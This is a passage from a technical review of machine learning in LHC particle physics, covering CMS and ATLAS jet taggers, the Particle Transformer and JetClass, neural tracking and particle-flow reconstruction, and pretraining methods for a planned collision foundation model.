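CMS went through a similar change, which Sarkar (2024) traces in *Run 3 performance and advances in heavy-flavor jet tagging in CMS*. The first CMS tagger combined a few vertex and track variables in a likelihood ratio. Deep neural networks followed in 2017, and then DeepJet, which processed individual particles with convolutional and recurrent networks. A recurrent network takes its inputs one after another, so physicists had to order the particles, although a jet has no natural order.

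ParticleNet, which CMS introduced early in the last run, treats a jet as an unordered cloud of particles. It links each particle to its nearest neighbours and uses those links to update the particle's description. It repeats this several times, finding the nearest neighbours again from the updated descriptions. At the same mistag rate, the share of b jets it tags is 3 to 7 percentage points higher than DeepJet's.

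ParticleNet made the most difference in the trigger, where CMS had been using much weaker taggers. A light version made for the processor farm rejects about five times as much background as the best trigger tagger of the previous run. This let CMS loosen its other requirements. Its trigger for Higgs pairs that decay to four separate b jets kept 18% of these events in the previous run, 37% in 2022 and 45% in 2023, when CMS also allowed it to record more events per second. By 2024 all the b-tagging triggers used ParticleNet, and according to *Performance of heavy-flavour jet identification in the CMS high-level trigger*, it made possible the first triggers designed for Higgs bosons that decay to charm quarks.

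Such gains have improved the search for Higgs pairs. For events with four separate b jets, CMS expected a limit more than twice as strong as earlier ones with the same amount of data. The new triggers and taggers contributed, as did better methods of selecting events and extracting the signal. In the 2022 and 2023 data, CMS found that Higgs pairs are produced at no more than 4.4 times the predicted rate.

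### The Particle Transformer

ParticleNet compares each particle only with its neighbours. The Particle Transformer of Qu, Li and Qian compares every particle with every other, and also gives the network some physics about each pair. Its attention operation is:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d + U) V

The network multiplies each particle's list of numbers by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value, which form the rows of Q, K and V. The product QKᵀ is a table with one entry for every pair of particles, and an entry is large when one particle's query matches the other's key. Dividing by √d, where d is the number of components in each key, stops the entries from growing with the length of the lists. The softmax function turns each row of the table into positive weights that add up to 1. Multiplying by V then gives each particle a weighted average of all the particles'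 values.

An ordinary transformer does all of this without U. In the Particle Transformer, U is a second table of pairs, calculated from four physical quantities:

- the angular distance between the two particles, Δ = √((y₁ − y₂)² + (φ₁ − φ₂)²), where y measures direction along the beam and φ is the angle around it
- the transverse momentum of the softer particle multiplied by this distance, k_T = min(p_T1, p_T2) Δ
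- the softer particle's share of the pair's transverse momentum, z = min(p_T1, p_T2)/(p_T1 + p_T2)
- the square of the pair's invariant mass, m² = (E₁ + E₂)² − |**p**₁ + **p**₂|², where **p** is momentum

A small network converts the logarithms of these quantities into eight numbers, one for each attention head. Softmax uses exponentials, so adding U to an entry multiplies the corresponding weight by e^U before the row is normalised. A U of 0.7 roughly doubles the weight one particle gives to another, and −0.7 roughly halves it.

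Suppose two particles in a jet have transverse momenta of 60 and 20 GeV. If they are 0.05 apart, k_T is 1 GeV and their invariant mass is about 1.7 GeV, so both could easily come from one b hadron, whose mass is about 5 GeV. If they are 0.5 apart, k_T is 10 GeV and the invariant mass is about 17 GeV, which is too high for a b hadron but quite possible for two particles from opposite sides of a Higgs decay. In both cases z is 0.25. The network has to learn how to use these differences, but it does not have to learn the formula for invariant mass first.

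U contains no new information, since all four quantities can be calculated from the energies and momenta that the network already receives, but it still helps. Qu and colleagues found that removing it reduced the rejection by about 10% for Higgs bosons decaying to b quarks, 30% for those decaying to charm quarks, and 46% for top quarks decaying to three quarks. Flare's designers will face a similar choice between building in known physics and having a larger model learn it from more data.

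### JetClass

Qu and colleagues also created JetClass, a public dataset of 100 million simulated jets for training, with another 25 million for validation and testing. Earlier public datasets were about a hundred times smaller. JetClass has ten classes of equal size. One consists of background jets from light quarks and gluons, and the other nine are:

- Higgs bosons that decay to b quarks, to charm quarks, to gluons, to four quarks, or to a lepton, a neutrino and two quarks
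- top quarks that decay to three quarks, or to a b quark, a lepton and a neutrino
- W bosons and Z bosons that decay to two quarks

All the jets are wide and have transverse momenta between 500 and 1,000 GeV. A jet contains 30 to 50 particles on average. For each particle, the dataset includes its energy, momentum, charge and type, and how far its track passes from the collision.

The table gives the rejection of light-quark and gluon jets at 50% signal efficiency. The convolutional network is the one used in DeepAK8, an earlier CMS tagger.

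| Model | Higgs to b quarks | Higgs to charm quarks | Top to three quarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 4,890 | 1,276 | 2,907 |
| ParticleNet | 7,634 | 2,475 | 10,526 |
| Transformer without U | 9,569 | 2,911 | 17,699 |
| Particle Transformer | 10,638 | 4,149 | 32,787 |

The Particle Transformer needed a large dataset to outperform ParticleNet. Trained on 2 million jets, it was about as good as ParticleNet at finding Higgs bosons that decay to b quarks, with a rejection of about 5,600 against 5,500. Trained on all 100 million, it was 39% better. It has almost six times as many parameters as ParticleNet, 2.1 million against 370,000, but needs about 40% fewer calculations per jet.

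These rejections are probably higher than a real experiment could achieve, because JetClass has no pile-up, uses a simplified detector simulation, and includes signal jets only if they contain all the quarks and charged leptons from the decay. The dataset is more useful for comparing models than for predicting how well they would perform in an experiment.

### The transformers CMS uses

CMS has adapted the Particle Transformer for both wide and ordinary jets. *Particle transformers for identifying Lorentz-boosted Higgs bosons* (CMS Collaboration, 2026) describes the version for wide jets, which sorts them into 37 classes. CMS trained it on 52 million simulated jets with three consumer graphics cards. It takes up to 128 particles and 10 secondary vertices as input. Its main purpose is to find Higgs bosons that decay to four quarks through two W bosons, which physicists had rarely tried to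 identify in a single jet. The tagger finds more than half of them at a background rejection of 100, meaning that one in 100 background jets passes. At the same efficiency, its rejection of light-quark and gluon jets is up to ten times that of DeepAK8.

If the tagger learned the mass of the Higgs boson, it would favour background jets with masses near 125 GeV, creating a false signal. To prevent this, CMS trained it on hypothetical Higgs bosons with masses from 15 to 250 GeV. This worked, but in a search for heavier particles, the tagger was about a third as efficient above 250 GeV as within the training range. Flare could have the same problem with collisions unlike those in its training data.

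CMS's Global Particle Transformer improves less on ParticleNet for the more familiar decay to two b quarks, which ParticleNet already identified well. It finds about 25% more of these jets than ParticleNet at a rejection of 1,000, but only 5% more at a rejection of 100.

CMS's best tagger for ordinary jets is the Unified Particle Transformer (UParT). It identifies b jets, c jets and tau decays, and also estimates the jet's energy (Sarkar 2026, *Machine learning in online and offline reconstruction and identification with CMS*). During training, CMS distorts the inputs to make UParT less sensitive to flaws in the simulation. UParT is also the first CMS tagger for strange-quark jets, which lack the long-lived hadrons that help identify b and c jets. It finds only about 20% of strange-quark jets at a mistag rate of one in 1,000.

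### Taus, electrons and muons

The tau lepton, a heavier relative of the electron, decays to hadrons about two thirds of the time. These decays usually produce a narrow jet with one or three charged particles, which is easy to confuse with an ordinary jet. The standard CMS tool for identifying them is DeepTau, a convolutional network that processes the particles in and around each tau candidate. *Physics Objects in CMS Run 3* (Seidel, 2026) reports that the current version, 2.5, mistakes 30 to 50% fewer jets for taus than version 2.1.

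DeepTau may eventually become unnecessary, because ParticleNet replaced it in the trigger in 2025 and both ParticleNet and UParT can also identify taus in recorded data. CMS is therefore already merging some identification tasks into one network, without using a foundation model. Electrons, photons and muons still have their own tools. For muons, CMS uses a classifier that combines track quality with how well the track's inner and outer parts match.

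Today's taggers also classify each jet separately. Qureshi (2026) argues in *PanopTag* that this wastes information, because jets in the same event can overlap or be related. In the Higgs example, the tagger classifies each of the two b jets without using the other. An event-level version of Flare could use both together, unlike a jet-level version.

### How much better could specialised taggers get?

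All these networks are far smaller than the planned model. If Flare really has as many parameters as GPT-3, it will be about 76,000 times the size of GN2. But a larger network is worthwhile only if the detector's measurements contain information that the smaller ones miss.

ATLAS has found that a larger tagger trained on more data performs better. It trained a tagger with 86 million parameters on 7.7 billion simulated jets and compared it with a current one with 12 million parameters, trained on 417 million jets. The larger tagger rejected up to 1.8 times as many c jets and 1.4 times as many light jets, as Giacalone reports. The improvement followed a regular trend with no sign of levelling off. This result comes from simulation, and it is not yet clear whether the gains will survive calibration on real data, according to CERN's *ATLAS scales up AI for jet physics and reveals flavour-tagging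 scaling laws*.

This is encouraging for Flare but also raises the standard it has to meet. The larger ATLAS tagger was still specialised, with about a two-thousandth of GPT-3's parameters. By the time Flare is ready, the experiments may be using GN3 or something larger, so beating GN2 would not be enough to show that they need a foundation model.

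## How is machine learning used to reconstruct collisions today?

A tagger can only work with the tracks and particles that earlier software has found, so physicists have also begun to build neural networks for those earlier steps, especially tracking and particle flow. In simulation, the best of these networks match or beat the conventional algorithms, but ATLAS and CMS still rely on conventional tracking and particle flow to process their data.

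### Tracking with graph networks

A graph is a set of points (nodes) joined by links (edges). In graph-network tracking, each node is a hit, and the network predicts which links join successive hits of the same particle. ATLAS is developing this method for its HL-LHC tracker in its GNN4ITk project. *ATLAS ITk GNN Track Reconstruction Chain* (Vallier, 2025) describes three steps: building the graph, scoring its links and extracting the tracks.

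An event with 200 collisions leaves about 300,000 hits in the new tracker. Linking every pair would produce tens of billions of edges, so the software has to rule out nearly all of them before the main network runs. One way is to use a lookup table called a module map. ATLAS built the table by simulating 90,000 top-quark events and recording which trios of detector modules a particle can cross in succession, and at what angles and distances. The software then links only hits that fit an entry in the table. The alternative, metric learning, uses a small network to assign each hit a position in an abstract space, placing hits that probably belong together close to each other. The software then links all hits within a certain radius of each other.

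*Double Metric Learning for Building Directed Graphs with Chain Connections* (Chan, 2026) addresses a flaw in metric learning. Suppose a particle leaves hits A, B and C, in that order. Training pulls A towards B and B towards C, which also brings A close to C. But A and C are not successive hits, so training also pushes them apart. Chan gives every hit two positions, S for links that start there and T for links that end there. For a true link from hit i to hit j, training minimises |S_i − T_j|². For a false one it minimises max(0, m − |S_i − T_j|²)², which is zero once the squared distance exceeds a margin m. S_A can then be close to T_B, and S_B close to T_C, without S_A being close to T_C. The change reduced the candidate links per event from 7.0 million to 6.6 million, while the share of true links included in the graph fell from 99.8% to 99.7%. Later steps cannot recover the missing 0.3%,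 because they can only choose among the candidates.

The main network then scores the links. It represents each hit as 128 numbers, and in eight rounds of "message passing" each hit receives information from the hits it is linked to. Vallier reports that the network keeps 98.2% of the true links and 92.6% of the links it keeps are true. The software then follows the remaining links from hit to hit, keeping the longest route where a path branches. A conventional track fit comes next.

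A particle leaves about nine hits in the tracker, so its track needs eight links, and a single missing link can split the track in two. With a link efficiency of 98.2%, only about 86% of tracks would keep all eight links if each link survived independently. The real share is probably higher because the errors cluster in difficult regions such as the strip layers.

Vallier nevertheless found the graph network competitive with the Kalman filter in simulated top-quark events. For this result, ATLAS had to lower the minimum number of hits per central track from nine to seven, because the software sometimes fails to combine two strip hits into the single point that the network needs. The number of tracks rose in proportion to pile-up, which suggests that few were false. The network did slightly worse at high momentum, where there were few training examples. One event took 0.51 seconds with the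 module map and 0.73 seconds with metric learning.

ATLAS has since tried to make the method faster and more robust. *Optimizations of the ATLAS ITk GNN reconstruction pipeline* (2025) describes new code for graphics processors. It also covers the first studies of detector defects and of electrons, which the earlier training had left out. In *From Prototyping to Production*, Caillou (2025), a developer of the method, considers it ready for large-scale deployment in the ATLAS software, but the new tracker will not produce real data until the HL-LHC starts.

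The trigger is a harder test. Its processor farm will spend roughly 80% of its computing power on tracking, according to Aparo (2026) in *Studies of track reconstruction performance in the ATLAS Event Filter*. The farm has to reconstruct 150,000 whole events a second, as well as small regions of the detector a million times a second, according to Wynne in *Regional reconstruction of tracks for the ATLAS Event Filter using GPU accelerators*. At half a second per event, the whole events alone would occupy 75,000 graphics processors, each handling one event at a time.

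*Tracking for the next ATLAS event filter with GNNs on GPUs* (Poreba, Vallier and colleagues, 2025) proposed a faster version of GNN4ITk for the farm. ATLAS has now decided to equip the farm with graphics processors as well as ordinary ones, according to *Studies of FPGA accelerated track reconstruction for the ATLAS Event Filter* (Sedlaczek, 2026). Conventional algorithms can use the same hardware, so the decision doesn't settle the matter in favour of neural networks. The prototypes that Wynne tested run traccc, a version of the conventional tracking software rewritten for graphics processors, and already reach the target rate for the small regions. In August 2026, Fazzino still described graph networks for the trigger as a "promising approach" in *Metric Learning for Graph Neural Network-Based Track Reconstruction*.

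Results from LHCb, another LHC experiment, suggest that a graph network can also find tracks more accurately. LHCb is developing a network called ETX4VELO for the detector closest to its beams, which records only about five collisions per crossing. *Review of Machine Learning for Real-Time Analysis at the Large Hadron Collider* (2025) reports that the network cut the share of false tracks from more than 2% to less than 1% and found 15% more of the electrons that leave a track only in that detector.

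### Tracking with transformers

Graph networks still need a lot of other software. At CERN's AI workshop in September 2025, Noemi Calace pointed out that the steps before and after the network are often specific to one experiment. The network also scores links without describing a whole track, so it can't easily assign one hit to two tracks. Calace proposed replacing the whole sequence with one network that turns hits into tracks.

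In *HEPTv2*, Miao, Govil and colleagues (2026) built a transformer that does this. Their simulated events have about 60,000 hits, so comparing every hit with every other would take 3.6 billion comparisons per attention operation, nearly all of them between unrelated hits. HEPTv2 instead sorts the hits into a list where those with similar directions are usually near each other. It then cuts the list into blocks of 1,024 hits and compares hits only within a block, which reduces comparisons about sixtyfold. Different attention heads use different random orderings, so neighbours separated in one ordering can still share a block in another.

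The second half of the network has 3,000 "track slots", more than the expected number of tracks. It scores every combination of slot and hit, and the hits assigned to one slot form a track. Unneeded slots stay empty. During training, a matching algorithm pairs each true track with the slot that fits it best, and that slot is penalised for missing or wrong hits. The network does this separately for three sectors of the detector, because tracks rarely cross between sectors. With a single sector instead of three, efficiency fell from 98.6% to 96.9%.

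The table compares HEPTv2 with earlier methods on TrackML, a public simulation of an HL-LHC tracker. Here a network has found a particle if more than half of a track's hits came from that particle and the track contains more than half of the particle's hits. *Curvature-Aware Edge Dynamic GNNs for Low-$p_T$ Track Reconstruction at HL-LHC* (2026) defines a track as fake if no single particle supplied more than half of its hits.

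| Method | Efficiency | Fake rate | Time per event |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACORN, the graph method behind GNN4ITk | 97.5% | 0.9% | 784 ms |
| OC-GNN, a graph network followed by clustering | 96.4% | 0.9% | 572 ms |
| Two-stage transformer | 94.1% | 0.7% | 99 ms |
| HEPT, followed by clustering | 89.6% | 3.3% | 106 ms |
| HEPTv2 | 98.6% | 0.8% | 15 ms |

*Transformers for Charged Particle Track Reconstruction in High Energy Physics* (2024) introduced a two-stage transformer, in which one network discards irrelevant hits before another builds the tracks. The first network kept 99.5% of the useful hits and raised their share of all remaining hits from 16% to 73%. The figures for this design come from a slightly easier test, with a minimum transverse momentum of 1.0 GeV instead of 0.9.

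HEPTv2 is about 50 times faster than ACORN and misses a little over half as many particles as ACORN does. Its running time grows almost in proportion to the number of hits, reaching about 150 milliseconds for 500,000. But Miao and colleagues tested it only on the pixel layers of an idealised detector. They left out the strips, which make up most of a real tracker's area, and the final track fit. The method is much further from use in an experiment than GNN4ITk.

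Benjamin Huth, who works on GNN4ITk, argued at the CERN workshop that conventional methods are already close to optimal for most ordinary tracks. Huth saw more potential for machine learning in difficult cases, such as electrons that radiate much of their energy, slow particles that loop inside the tracker, and tracks that start far from the beam.

Energetic jets are another such case, because their particles are so close together that several can contribute to one hit. ATLAS has tested a transformer that can assign such a hit to more than one track. Giacalone reports that in simulated jets above 1 TeV, the transformer found close to 80% of charged particles, compared with fewer than 60% for the standard software. The extra tracks could help GN2, which loses much of its efficiency in these jets. ATLAS regards the transformer as a proof of concept.

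### MLPF: particle flow with a transformer

Particle flow combines tracks and calorimeter clusters into one list of particles, which is closer to what CERN wants from Flare. Joosep Pata and colleagues have developed a machine-learned version, MLPF, with CMS. The latest paper on it is *Full event interpretation with machine-learning-based particle-flow reconstruction in the CMS detector* (CMS Collaboration, 2026).

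Conventional software still finds the tracks and clusters. MLPF takes in all of them at once, about 5,000 per event, each as one token. A track's input includes its momentum, charge, number of hits and the places where it should enter the calorimeters. A cluster's input includes its energy, position, time and shape. The conventional algorithm links tracks to clusters by fixed rules, which physicists have to retune when the detector changes. MLPF learns from simulation how tracks and clusters are related.

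#### Matching tokens to true particles

To train the network, CMS first had to define the correct output for each event. The simulation records every particle, but some miss the detector or have too little energy to leave a signal. CMS includes only particles that leave hits, either directly or through their decay products. It then assigns each one to a single token. A charged particle goes to its track, and a neutral particle goes to the cluster where it left most of its energy. Any remaining tokens, such as a cluster from a charged hadron already represented by its track, count as empty.

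This scheme makes the training stable, but it limits MLPF in two ways. First, CMS labels a charged hadron as neutral if the software failed to find its track. For the lost pion in the Higgs example, MLPF learns to give the same wrong answer as conventional particle flow. Second, when neutral particles share a cluster, CMS adds their energies and keeps only the type of the largest contributor, so a photon and a neutral kaon in one cluster are labeled as one particle.

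#### What the network predicts

For each token, MLPF predicts whether it represents a particle, which type of particle it is, and the particle's momentum and energy. The last two predictions are corrections to the measured values. For energy, the network predicts

E′ = log(E_true / E_token)

If a neutral hadron with an energy of 12 GeV produced a cluster measured at 10 GeV, the correct value is log(12/10), or about 0.18. These corrections stay within a narrow range whether the particle has 1 GeV or 1,000 GeV, which makes training more stable.

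The training minimises the sum of three errors over all the tokens in an event:

L = Σ_i [10 L_particle + L_type + L_momentum]

L_particle measures how well the network separates tokens that represent a particle from empty ones. L_type penalises the wrong particle type, with extra weight on examples the network classifies poorly, because some types are much rarer than others. L_momentum adds up the squared errors in energy, transverse momentum and direction. Since E′ is a ratio, a 10% error would count equally for low-energy and high-energy particles. CMS therefore multiplies the energy and momentum errors by the square root of the particle's transverse momentum, so an error on a 100 GeV particle counts ten times as much as the same relative error on a 1 GeV particle.

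MLPF has 5.1 million parameters, about twice as many as GN2. It consists mainly of two stacks of three transformer layers each, one for identifying particles and one for measuring them. CMS trained it on about 13 million simulated events, which took around 60 hours on eight graphics processors.

#### How its cost grows

With 5,000 tokens, each attention operation involves 25 million pairs. Storing a table of that size for every layer and head would take a lot of memory, so CMS uses FlashAttention, which computes the table in small pieces and never stores all of it. The result is the same, but memory use grows in proportion to the number of tokens instead of its square. The number of comparisons still grows with the square.

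Processing time is not yet a problem for events from the last run. MLPF takes about 20 milliseconds per event on a graphics processor, and the time hardly varies, even for events that the conventional algorithm processes slowly. The conventional algorithm takes about 110 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, where MLPF would need a few seconds. MLPF's speed advantage therefore depends partly on the hardware, since CMS has no complete version of the conventional algorithm for graphics processors. Particle flow currently accounts for only a small part of the total reconstruction time.

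#### Results in simulation and on real data

MLPF measures jets better than conventional particle flow. In simulated events with 55 to 75 pile-up collisions, its energy resolution was 10–20% better for jets with transverse momenta between 30 and 100 GeV. Giacalone puts the largest improvement at about 25%. CMS found the gain in both top-quark events and events with ordinary jets. The training loss has no term for jets, so the improvement must come from better reconstruction of individual particles. The improvement shrinks above 100 GeV, probably because the training sample contained few such jets.

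Suppose a Higgs boson decays to two b jets of 100 GeV, each measured with the typical uncertainty of 10%. The uncertainty on the boson's mass is then about 9 GeV, and a 10–20% better resolution would reduce it to between 7 and 8 GeV. A real analysis might gain less, since CMS already corrects b-jet energies with other networks, which may recover some of the same information.

The results for individual particles are more mixed. MLPF finds more neutral hadrons than the conventional algorithm without producing more false ones. It also finds more charged hadrons and photons, but with slightly more false ones. It does a little worse for electrons, some of which it misidentifies as charged hadrons, and about equally well for muons.

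CMS has also run MLPF on a small sample of real collisions from 2024. It describes this as the first time any LHC experiment has tested a machine-learned reconstruction on real data. It selected events with two jets in nearly opposite directions and reconstructed each event with both algorithms. The transverse momenta of two such jets should almost balance, so the typical imbalance shows how precisely an algorithm measures them. The two algorithms gave consistent results, except that MLPF more often found a large momentum imbalance across the whole event, as it had in simulation.

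The test showed that MLPF works on real events but did not confirm the better resolution. It was not well suited to this because the trigger required one jet above 125 GeV, beyond the range where MLPF has its clearest advantage. CMS says it needs further comparisons between data and simulation before it can use MLPF in production. For the HL-LHC, it will also have to retrain the network for a new detector and about three times as much pile-up. At the CERN workshop, Pata, Mokhtar and Rovere proposed to start on this by connecting MLPF to the software for CMS's new endcap calorimeter, and to find out whether MLPF is fast enough for the trigger.

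### HGPflow: sharing energy between particles

A rival method, HGPflow, directly addresses the problem of shared clusters. It treats an event as a hypergraph, in which one link can join any number of nodes. The nodes are tracks and calorimeter deposits, and each particle is a link that joins all the signals it contributed to. *Reconstructing particles in jets using set transformer and hypergraph prediction networks* (2022) describes how the network first predicts the share of each node's energy that came from each possible particle. A second stage then predicts the particles' types and momenta.

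If a photon left 6 GeV and a neutral kaon left 4 GeV in the same cluster, the correct table entries would be 0.6 and 0.4. MLPF would instead be trained to predict a single 10 GeV photon. The table also shows physicists which signals the network used for each particle.

The first version of HGPflow handled single jets with at most 30 particles. In *HGPflow*, Kakati, Dreyer and colleagues (2024) extended it to whole events by dividing each event into smaller parts. This reduces computation and prevents the network from learning long-range patterns that are typical of the simulated process and would bias its results for other processes. The extended version outperformed both conventional particle flow and another machine-learning model on most measures. The tests did not use the CMS detector, so the results can't be compared directly with those of MLPF in CMS.

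### Separate steps or joint training?

All these networks fit into an otherwise conventional chain. GNN4ITk replaces track finding but keeps the conventional track fit. CMS can switch to MLPF by changing one setting in its software, and the programs before and after MLPF run as usual.

Physicists have good reasons to reconstruct collisions in steps. When a result looks wrong, they can check the hits, tracks, clusters and particles in turn until they find the fault. They can calibrate each step against real data and repair one without changing the others, as CMS did when it added a tracking pass for inactive pixel modules. Changing one step still creates work in later ones. CMS had to derive new jet-energy corrections for MLPF, and it has not yet retuned the dedicated electron and muon software that uses MLPF's output. Changing a network that performed every step could mean repeating all the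 calibrations at once.

Peter McKeown made this case at the CERN workshop. McKeown's project would reconstruct particles from individual hits in a sequence of steps, some learned and some conventional. If detector conditions changed, physicists would retrain only the affected part. McKeown also doubted that one network could work directly on all the hits of a very finely divided detector.

In a chain, each step is tuned for its own goal, which may not suit the later steps. A track finder tuned for overall efficiency gives no special weight to the two or three tracks that reveal a b hadron. It also has to make a final decision about each hit without information from the calorimeters or the tagger. Joint training uses the error in the final answer to adjust every part of the network, including the earliest layers. If missing a displaced track often spoils the b tag, training will push the first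 layers to preserve the hits of such tracks. The network can also keep an uncertain combination of hits until energy deposits support it or rule it out.

HEPTv2 provides some evidence that joint training works. It found 98.6% of particles, while its predecessor, which left the final grouping of hits to a separate clustering program, found 89.6%. Miao and colleagues changed other parts of the design too, so joint training may not explain the whole difference. They also trained the first half of the network on two extra tasks, recognising useful hits and grouping those from the same particle. Without these tasks, the share of particles found fell to 96.3%. GN2 benefits similarly from its auxiliary tasks.

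This suggests a compromise, which is to train one network jointly but have it predict tracks and clusters as intermediate steps. Physicists could still inspect those steps and compare them with real data, although they could not replace one without retraining at least part of the rest. Size remains an obstacle, because an HL-LHC event has about 60 times as many points in the ATLAS tracker alone as MLPF has tokens, and so about 3,600 times as many pairs to compare. A model that started from hits would need something like HEPTv2's restricted comparisons, and would still have to connect hits in the tracker with energy deposits a metre or more away.

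## How can a model be pretrained on simulated collisions?

CERN and Mistral have not announced how they will present collisions to Flare or what task they will pretrain it on. Physicists have tested the main options for both on single jets, mostly from JetClass, a dataset of 100 million simulated jets, using networks thousands of times smaller than GPT-3.

Most of the pretraining tasks researchers have tried are self-supervised, meaning the data supplies the correct answers. A language model, for example, learns to predict the next word of a text, and the correct answer is the word that comes next. Supervised training needs separate labels, such as "top-quark jet".

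### Raw numbers or a codebook?

A text is a sequence of words from a fixed vocabulary, whereas the particles in a jet have no natural order and their momenta and directions can take any value. The lack of order is easy to handle, because a transformer ignores order unless its designers add information about each token's position.

Designers can feed continuous values directly into the network, as ATLAS does with the tracks in GN2, or replace each particle with an entry from a codebook, a fixed list of typical particles that serves as a vocabulary. Physicists often call the second option tokenisation, although a particle described by raw numbers is also a token in the sense used here. A codebook lets designers borrow methods from language models, which predict a probability for every word in their vocabulary.

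The simplest codebook is a grid. Dividing transverse momentum and the two angles into 21 ranges each gives 21³ = 9,261 cells. But with seven quantities per particle, the same division would produce 1.8 billion cells. Physicists therefore usually train a network called a vector-quantised variational autoencoder to build the codebook. It works in three steps:

1. An encoder turns each particle into a short list of numbers.
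2. The software replaces this list with the nearest entry in the codebook.
3. A decoder turns the entry back into a momentum and a direction.

Training adjusts the encoder, decoder and codebook together until the output resembles the input. If the encoder and decoder are transformers, the meaning of an entry can vary slightly with the other particles in the jet, so the same number of entries covers more possibilities.

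The conversion still loses precision. *OmniJet-α* (Birk, Hallin and Kasieczka, 2024) measured the loss by converting simulated jets to codebook entries and back. For jets from top quarks, which have a mass of about 173 GeV, the jet mass typically changed by 8.3 GeV with a codebook of 512 entries and by 4.0 GeV with one of 8,192. When the network encoded each particle without using the others, the masses also shifted by about 15 GeV on average. A classifier trained on the converted jets was less accurate than one trained on the originals, and codebooks with more than 4,096 entries brought little further improvement.

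Other experiments confirm that codebook entries are a poor choice of input. Golling, Heinrich and colleagues (2024), in *Masked Particle Modeling on Sets*, pretrained some networks on raw numbers and others on codebook entries, froze their parameters and added a simple classifier to sort jets into the ten JetClass classes. The classifier was right 56.8% of the time with raw numbers and 51.1% with codebook entries. Birk, Hallin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing next token prediction based pre-training for jet foundation models*, found that raw numbers were better even without pretraining, whether they trained the classifier on 1,000 jets or 100 million. They settled on a network that receives raw numbers but still predicts codebook entries.

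### Predicting hidden particles

Golling and colleagues introduced a pretraining task called masked particle modelling. It hides some of the particles in a jet and trains the network to work out what they were from the rest. The idea comes from BERT, a language model that learned by filling in missing words. For each hidden particle, the network assigns a probability to every codebook entry, and training minimises

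L = −(1/|M|) Σ_{i∈M} log p(x_i | visible particles)

where M is the set of hidden particles, |M| is their number and x_i is the correct entry for particle i.

An invented jet of four particles shows how this works. For simplicity, it has only one angle, measured from the jet's axis.

| Particle | Transverse momentum | Angle from the axis | Codebook entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 GeV | −0.10 | 17 |
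| B | 30 GeV | +0.12 | 42 |
| C | 15 GeV | +0.08 | 8 |
| D | 5 GeV | +0.04 | 63 |

Suppose the software hides B and D. The network can learn from many jets that the momenta on the two sides of the axis balance. Multiplying momentum by angle gives −5.0 for A and +1.2 for C, so the hidden particles must contribute +3.8 between them. This suggests that at least one of them is energetic and on the positive side. If the network gives a probability of 0.5 to entry 42 for B and 0.1 to entry 63 for D, the loss is −½ (ln 0.5 + ln 0.1), or about 1.5. Training lowers the loss by raising these probabilities.

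The same placeholder stands for every hidden particle, so a network that ignores order would make the same prediction for B and D. Golling and colleagues solved this by giving the last part of the network the particles' ranking by momentum. They discard that part after pretraining, so the rest of the network still treats the jet as unordered. Adding the ranking raised the accuracy of the later classifier from 54.1% to 56.8%.

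Accuracy fell to 48.9% when the network predicted each particle's momentum and direction directly, without a codebook. This may be because some particles, such as D, could be in more than one place. D has so little momentum that it hardly affects the balance, and it could plausibly lie near A or near B. A network that minimises the average squared error would place it in between, where there is probably nothing. With a codebook, the network can assign some probability to each position.

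Leigh, Klein and colleagues (2024) improved this first version considerably in *Is Tokenization Needed for Masked Particle Modelling?* They added particle types and track displacements to the input, trained for longer, and replaced the small network that made the predictions with a transformer. In the same test with frozen parameters, accuracy rose to 83.3% for direct prediction and 84.0% for a codebook made by simple clustering. The transformer helped most, narrowing the gap between the two methods from 10.5 percentage points to 2.2, so a codebook is no longer essential even for the output.

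The pretrained networks were also better than networks without pretraining at grouping tracks by vertex and finding tracks from b and c hadrons, on a second simulated dataset with lower-energy jets and a different detector. This is encouraging for Flare, which would also have to handle several tasks. But the benefit depended on how many labelled jets were available. With 10,000, one pretrained network classified JetClass jets as well as a network trained from scratch on a million. With 100 million, the pretrained networks reached 85.0–85.3% and the network trained from scratch 84.3%.

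### Generating the next particle

OmniJet-α uses the method behind GPT models, which is to predict what comes next. This requires an order, so Birk and colleagues sorted the particles by decreasing transverse momentum and added start and stop markers. The training minimises

L = −Σ_j log p(x_j | start, x_1, …, x_{j−1})

where the sum runs over all the particles and the stop marker.

The example jet becomes the sequence start, 17, 42, 8, 63, stop, so the network makes five predictions. It predicts 17 from the start marker alone, 42 from the start marker and 17, and so on. If it assigns probabilities of 0.02, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 to the correct answers, the probability of the whole jet is their product, 0.00001, and the loss is −ln 0.00001, or about 11.5. The network can use only A when it predicts B, whereas in the masked task it could also use C.

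The trained network can also produce new jets. It begins with the start marker, draws an entry at random according to the predicted probabilities, adds it to the sequence and repeats until it draws the stop marker. The decoder then turns the entries into particles. Birk and colleagues trained a classifier to separate generated jets from simulated ones that had passed through the same codebook. The classifier scored 0.54 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

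OmniJet-α was the first model to show that learning to generate jets also helps with classifying them. After fine-tuning on only 100 labelled jets, it distinguished top-quark jets from quark and gluon jets with about 85% accuracy. The same network without pretraining needed more than 10,000 to match that. The test was fairly easy, however, because the pretraining jets came from the same dataset and were of the same two kinds.

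Physicists have since extended the model to tau leptons and to real data. In *Aspen Open Jets*, Amram, Anzalone and colleagues (2024) pretrained it on 178 million jets recorded by CMS.

In 2025, Birk and colleagues compared next-particle prediction with masked prediction, using raw numbers as input for both. Masked pretraining produced better top taggers. To find out why, they repeated it but restricted the model to processing each particle using only the particles before it, as in next-particle prediction. Most of the advantage disappeared, so it must have come mainly from using all the visible particles to process each one. Training on both tasks together gave a tagger almost as good as masked prediction alone, and the model still generated jets as well as before.

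CERN's list of tasks for Flare does not include generating collisions, so next-particle prediction would be useful only if it improved reconstruction or identification. For classification, it has so far been the weaker choice.

### Predicting a representation

Both of these tasks make the network predict details that may be close to random, such as the exact direction of a soft particle. Bardhan, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *HEP-JEPA*, tried to avoid this with a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), a method developed for images. The network predicts an abstract description of the hidden part of the jet, in the form of a list of numbers that it has learned to compute. It does this in three steps:

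1. The software groups neighbouring particles into patches, each of which becomes one token.
2. One transformer, the context encoder, processes a visible part of the jet. Another, the target encoder, processes the whole jet.
3. A third network, the predictor, uses the context encoder's output to predict the target encoder's output for the hidden patches.

The loss is the average distance between prediction and target:

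L = (1/M) Σ_i D(ŝ_i, s_i)

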